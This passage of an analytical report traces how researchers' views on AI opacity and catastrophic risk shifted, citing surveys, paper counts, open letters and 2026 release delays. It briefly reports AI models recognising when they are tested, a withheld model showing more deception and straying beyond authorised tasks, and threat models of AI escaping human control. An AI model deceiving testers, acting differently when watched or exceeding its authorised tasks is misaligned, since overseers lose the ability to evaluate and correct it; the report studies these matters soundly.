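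The question can't establish that researchers don't mind black boxes. It assumes the trade-off between accuracy and explanation that Rudin calls a myth for many kinds of data, so anyone who agrees with her has no suitable answer. A researcher who knows that LIME and SHAP can contradict each other might also care a great deal about opacity but see little value in requiring an explanation for every decision. Age may explain some of the gap. Among the British public, leaving decisions to humans was the most popular choice for people aged 45 and over and the least popular for those aged 18 to 24.

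The question also does not mention what the AI is deciding, which matters to the public. When the same survey asked about particular uses, 52% of public respondents worried that AI would make decisions about job applications harder to understand, but only 32% had a similar worry about AI that looks for cancer in scans. Researchers might make the same distinction if asked.

Public interest in explanations has since grown. In 2022/23, 54% said that clear explanations of how AI works would make them more comfortable with it. In the 2024/25 round of the survey, reported by the research institute NatCen, 61% said the same about having access to information on how AI makes decisions. UCL surveyed researchers only once, so there is no way to tell whether their views changed in the same way.

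### Safety specialists and newer surveys

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to assess 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. It scored each area's "promise" by multiplying its importance by its tractability, meaning how likely further work is to make progress.

This score, importance multiplied by tractability, is useful to a funder, but it does not measure how much specialists worry about opacity. Suppose a specialist rates two research goals out of five on each quality. Understanding the whole of a large network gets 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, a score of 10. A better test for dangerous abilities gets 4 for each, a score of 16. The specialist would recommend funding the test first while believing that the lack of understanding is the greater problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar judgement in 2025 when it gave sparse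 autoencoders a lower priority.

Other surveys concern safety more than opacity. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. This is weak evidence of what members would give up for safety, because few people would openly prefer an unacceptable balance. Of those surveyed, 76% also thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Judging by UCL's respondents, people who hold that view are also less inclined to worry about losing control of such intelligence.

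AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, with 1,580 researchers taking part. It summed up their expectations in the title of the resulting paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

A more recent survey suggests that researchers have become warier of rapid progress. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier models. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. That question measured optimism rather than support for a slowdown, and it told respondents to assume that any change in pace would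 affect every project equally. The results therefore can't show exactly how far opinion has moved, but a majority for slowing down would have been surprising in 2023.

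## What changed minds, and whether the same pressures apply to safety warnings

The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 47% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, but AI Impacts did not ask them what had changed their minds. Interest in opacity grew over the same years. Possible reasons include model mistakes that anyone could see, the EU's adoption of the GDPR, research funding from DARPA and later the AI companies, free explanation software, and far more capable models. The field also grew so fast that average opinion could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

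### What the publication counts show

Research on interpretability grew much faster than the field as a whole. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that works on "interpretable machine learning" in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, rose from 4 to 960 over the same decade. If they had grown at the same rate as the conference papers, there would have been about 40. The comparison is rough because the database covers many more disciplines than the five conferences, but the difference is very large.

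The phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" spread even more suddenly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 2 works in 2017, 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024. The rise began soon after DARPA's first payments and the release of SHAP in 2017, and around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered. Some of the increase also reflects a change of label. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), machine learning papers that use the word "explainable" have outnumbered those that use "interpretable" since 2022, although research under the "interpretable" label started earlier.

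Paper counts have become less reliable now that AI tools make papers easy to write. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that submissions to the workshop they chair rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, so single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the increase in submissions. An AI-text detector flagged single-author papers more often than others. The chairs rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract made no sense or the citations were badly fabricated. Attendance is harder to inflate, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people came to the 2025 event.

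Explainability research grew, but few papers tested whether the explanations work. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a human study in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, though they probably missed some because they read only the 253 that contained certain search terms. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It found a new method in 77%, user studies in 11%, and a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve in 11%. The researchers, who include Rudin, checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88%. Lipton had complained in 2017 that careers in the field depended on publishing new algorithms, and these figures suggest that part of the growth came from that incentive.

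### Newcomers and converts

The average opinion in a field can change just because new people join. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, 30% of whom worry about opacity, and gains 9,000 newcomers, 60% of whom worry. The share who worry rises from 30% to 57%, even if none of the original members change their minds.

Machine learning has grown rapidly. ICLR, one of its main conferences, published 198 papers in 2017 and 2,261 in 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025). Most of the 2024 authors were probably new to the conference, since the earlier authors are unlikely to have increased their output elevenfold. AI Impacts sampled recent authors, so its 2016 and 2023 surveys mostly describe different people.

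If newcomers explain the shift, people who were already prominent in 2015 should have kept their views, and many did. LeCun still put performance first, while Caruana and Rudin had preferred readable models before the subject was popular. Mechanistic interpretability also fits this explanation, because it recruited many people from outside machine learning who already believed that AI might be dangerous.

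It is hard to find a well-known researcher who publicly moved from thinking opacity unimportant to thinking it important. Neel Nanda changed his mind about how fully researchers can understand a model, but he had worked on that problem throughout. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was about how dangerous AI might become, and it was compatible with his earlier view that people, like models, can't explain their own decisions. But public statements are a poor guide to what thousands of less famous researchers think, and only a survey that questioned the same people more than once could measure how many changed their minds.

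### Failures, laws and money

The asthma rule fits poorly with the idea that visible failures changed minds. Caruana's group found it in the mid-1990s, but the field took little notice for about twenty years. By 2015, lenders, hospitals and courts were using more predictions about individuals, and the story seemed more relevant.

Failures can also support either side of the argument. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. In a well-known example from 2014, a network correctly identified a picture of a panda, but labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence. Someone who wants interpretability can say that nobody understood what the network had learned about pandas. LeCun could reply that the developers needed a harder test. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when it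 was being tested is stronger evidence for looking inside models, because in that case the ordinary tests had failed.

The AI Incident Database, which records harm from AI, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *Responsible AI*, 2026). These figures cover incidents of every kind, and the increase partly reflects wider use and perhaps better reporting. Nobody can compare them with a record of attitudes to opacity, because the standardised data needed to track explainability does not exist (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026).

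Legal pressure should have had the most effect where the law applied. The KDnuggets poll showed no sign that Europeans were more concerned than North Americans, and only 3 of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed gave compliance as a goal of their explanations. But in a 2024 survey of 759 business leaders, reported in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 65% said the GDPR influenced their organisation's decisions about responsible AI, and 41% said the same of the AI Act. The question covered privacy and security as well as explanation, so it doesn't show that these companies explained more decisions. Laws also bind organisations, and a company can hire compliance staff without changing its engineers' attitudes.

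The effect of research money is easier to test because DARPA's programme ended in 2021. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 934 works on explainable AI in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2024, whereas output should have fallen if researchers had studied explanation mainly for the grants. DARPA may have helped start a subject that other funders then supported, and it certainly helped spread the name. At the laboratories, researchers seem to have believed in the work before the money came. Olah studied circuits at OpenAI before he left to help found Anthropic, which then paid for a much larger team.

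### Tools, capability and commercial interest

The spread of LIME and SHAP suggests that practitioners adopt what is easy to use. About 53% of Moshkovitz's respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. This helps explain why British financial firms still relied on Shapley values years after researchers had shown how to make those values misleading. About three quarters of the respondents said explanations had helped at least moderately, though people who found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer the survey. Even so, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

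The availability of tools, as an explanation, fits the appeal to protect chains of thought even better. Reasoning models gave developers a readable record without extra work, and within a year 41 researchers had asked them to preserve it. The explanation does not fit sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority after comparing them with a simpler method. Interpretability research also does not necessarily change how other people build models. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) found that papers on language processing cite even the most popular interpretability work mainly as background.

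Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer LeCun's argument against Rahimi that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. They say deep learning researchers could make progress without a theory because they could see accuracy improve. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so another hundred methods may only add confusion.

More capable models could push opinion in either direction. If a model diagnoses cancer better than any doctor, people have more reason to use it without an explanation, as in Hinton's example of the surgeon, but also more reason to understand it, because more patients depend on it. Capability clearly raised concern at the laboratories, since Amodei based his case for interpretability on how powerful the next models would be. The effect was weaker in the wider field, where most of the growth in support for safety research came before ChatGPT and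 the typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not rise.

Commercial interest explains much of what companies did. They mostly gave explanations to their own engineers, not to customers, who might have used them to complain. When recurrent depth offered performance at lower cost, OpenAI reportedly accepted some loss of readable reasoning. In the survey of business leaders, 40% considered explainability a relevant risk and 31% were doing something about it. Self-interest does less to explain why Google's researchers published unfavorable results about their own methods, both saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, although those results did not threaten a major product.

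Jenna Burrell, whose account of opacity had started with secrecy, thinks the influence goes further. In a journal introduction quoted in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she and Jacob Metcalf argue that a small group of industrialists appears to limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. Most researchers who answered the UCL survey had a related concern, that the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

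### Enchantment and certainty

Sociologists have tried to explain why people accept technologies they don't understand. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) starts from Max Weber's idea that the modern world is disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet experts describe it as magic because they can't say why it works so well. Campolo and Crawford quote Stuart Russell calling its success "still a kind of magic" and Pedro Domingos, in 2012, on the "black art" of building such systems.

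Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism, because it presents a system as beyond explanation but uniquely able to reveal the truth about people. Their most troubling example is a 2018 study that used photographs from a dating site to predict sexual orientation. The model was right about 81% of the time for men, against 61% for human judges. The researchers could not fully explain why, but they suggested that faces contain information the human brain cannot perceive, and said the result was consistent with a disputed theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that a high score had taken the place of a causal explanation. They also think such talk protects developers, who can say that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

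This account predicts that success will make people more tolerant of opacity, which fits LeCun and Hinton's arguments from performance. It fits Rahimi less well, since he compared machine learning with alchemy to demand better experiments. Campolo and Crawford also acknowledge that some experts use magical language critically. Amodei admits that nobody understands his company's models and treats this as a reason to investigate them. Admitting ignorance can therefore excuse a developer or create an obligation, depending on what the developer does next.

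Donald MacKenzie, who had studied how engineers judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. People who build a technology see its problems at first hand and are often unsure about it. People one step away, such as managers who rely on it, hear mainly about the results and are the most certain. Outsiders are also doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident group in the middle forms the trough.

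Several findings about opacity fit this pattern. Researchers who study the internals of language models say they understand only fragments, while data scientists in the 2020 experiment trusted explanation charts partly because the software was popular. Members of the public were more likely than AI researchers to want explanations. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the UCL survey that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. The data support this only loosely, because the survey did not measure how closely each person worked with the most advanced models. Researchers were also much more positive about AI than the public was. Among researchers, 87% thought its benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of people in a British survey.

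Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. If they mostly use models that other people built, they belong in MacKenzie's certainty trough. If they build the newest models themselves, the finding contradicts his theory. In either case, distance from the technology can't explain why Hinton changed his mind. He was as close to neural networks as anyone both in 2018, when he confidently opposed demands for explanation, and in 2023, when he issued his warning.

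### How the field received warnings about dangerous AI

Warnings about uncontrollable machines are much older than deep learning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more capable. Most machine learning researchers could ignore such warnings for decades because their programs struggled with basic tasks, such as recognising a cat.

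In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Hinton, Norvig and LeCun. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development. Its research agenda ranged from checking software for errors to keeping control of very capable systems. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

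The more dramatic warnings did not persuade the field. At the end of 2017, Axios wrote that prominent people were still warning about superintelligence, but that those who called the fears exaggerated had gained more converts because AI was nowhere near superhuman intelligence. Hinton told Axios that the year had brought a lot of progress but no breakthrough as spectacular as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016.

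People who took the danger seriously were also building a community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four activities that held it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read a book on superintelligence in a campus group, get career advice from a charity, join an AI company and post research on the same forums that first drew them in. Donations helped the community grow, including large sums in 2022 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund closed when his business collapsed. Members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

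Ahmed and colleagues explain well how newcomers could bring a set of beliefs into the laboratories. They also note that the community reinforced its own ideas, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults by building separate institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. These social pressures are little evidence either way about whether the warnings are correct. DARPA also paid people to adopt a shared vocabulary and attend the same meetings, and the problem of opacity was still real.

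The account also can't explain the most influential converts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed it. In May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. Both men were already established in the field, and both said that the abilities of recent models had surprised them. This is the best evidence that capability can change an expert's mind.

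Later that May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October, according to a reader's notes on the article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Hinton and Bengio were first authors on a paper that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control".

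LeCun was not persuaded. He told the BBC in June 2023 that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made jets very reliable by improving them step by step. He had defended deep learning similarly in his reply to Rahimi. The turbojet analogy assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, which Hinton and Bengio dispute.

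Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected on different grounds in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and their case does not depend on AI remaining weak. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, that ability on a test is not the same as power in the world, and that people can keep control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few companies, because such restrictions could concentrate power. A critic can reply that companies may voluntarily hand over control to AI if it saves money. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some warnings say too little about how a very intelligent model would become able to overpower everyone else.

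Signatories of the letters and the statement gave up little by signing, and no leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause. In 2026 two laboratories accepted some delay. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, but did so to improve its filters against misuse.

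These decisions are better evidence of concern than a signature, though the companies gave up little by making them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI held back its model because of how it behaved in tests. It did not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings first, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale that autumn despite the dispute over its hidden reasoning. LeCun's 2017 standard, to test thoroughly and not release what fails, would have led to the same decision.

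### The two histories compared

| Pressure | Effect on views of opacity | Effect on views of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | Weak alone; the asthma case went largely unnoticed for two decades | Weak at first; a failed alignment test stopped a release in 2026 |
| Law | Changed compliance work more than opinion | Little role in the 2023 conversions |
| Research money | Helped to start and name a field that outlasted DARPA's grants | Built a separate community before most of the field was interested |
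| Usable tools | Spread easily, even after strong criticism | Made some present dangers testable |
| More capable models | Raised the stakes but also made good performance more persuasive | The main reason that Hinton and Bengio gave |
| Commercial interest | Favoured explanations for engineers | Favours testing and research over long delays |
| Newcomers | Probably important, especially in the laboratories | Important, though some leading figures also converted |

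In both histories, agreement was broadest when it required the least of people. Kaggle's respondents valued explanation more than they practised it. LeCun and Hinton both signed a letter in favour of safety research in 2015, but later disagreed openly about whether AI might cause human extinction. If this pattern holds, laboratories will readily adopt safety measures that also improve their products, such as tests that catch an agent exceeding its instructions, but will be slower to adopt measures that only reduce a risk to other people.

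Law may matter more for safety than its effect on opinion suggests. The GDPR changed companies' conduct somewhat without changing their data scientists' minds, and a rule on testing dangerous models could affect laboratories in the same way. But laboratories might resist such a rule. The Austrian company held out for years over one customer's score, and a laboratory would have far more at stake.

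Interpretability and catastrophic risk also entered the field by different routes. Interpretability researchers had a workshop at ICML by 2016, where sceptics such as Lipton could criticise their work in front of colleagues. Much of the early work on catastrophic risk appeared on forums whose readers already shared its assumptions. This probably slowed its acceptance and may have left weak arguments unchallenged for longer.

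### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone with a trained network can confirm that it is opaque. The dispute was always about how much this matters, and researchers could study that with existing models and real patients. Some warnings about AI, however, concern systems that nobody has built, and no experiment on a current model can show directly whether a far more capable one will escape human control. Evidence from current models still helps. If a model deceives its testers, the claim that training never produces deception is false, but researchers still can't be sure how a more capable successor will behave.

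Safety failures may also leave less time for learning than opacity did. Once doctors saw the asthma rule, they could correct it, and even a hospital that had used the faulty model could have stopped after the first deaths. People who warn of extinction believe that the worst failure might leave nobody able to correct it. If they are right, the field can't wait for a visible failure to settle the argument, as it often did with opacity. LeCun expects smaller failures to come first and engineers to learn from them. The incidents of 2026 support him to the extent that laboratories noticed problems and responded, but that doesn't mean every future problem will give the same warning.

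A lender can often replace a black-box credit-scoring model with a readable one that is just as accurate. A frontier laboratory has no equally capable model that it knows to be safe, so caution means releasing less or waiting. A laboratory that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors, and its pause may hardly reduce the risk to everyone else. A lender that switches to a readable model does not have this problem, because it loses nothing if a rival keeps an unreadable model of the same accuracy.
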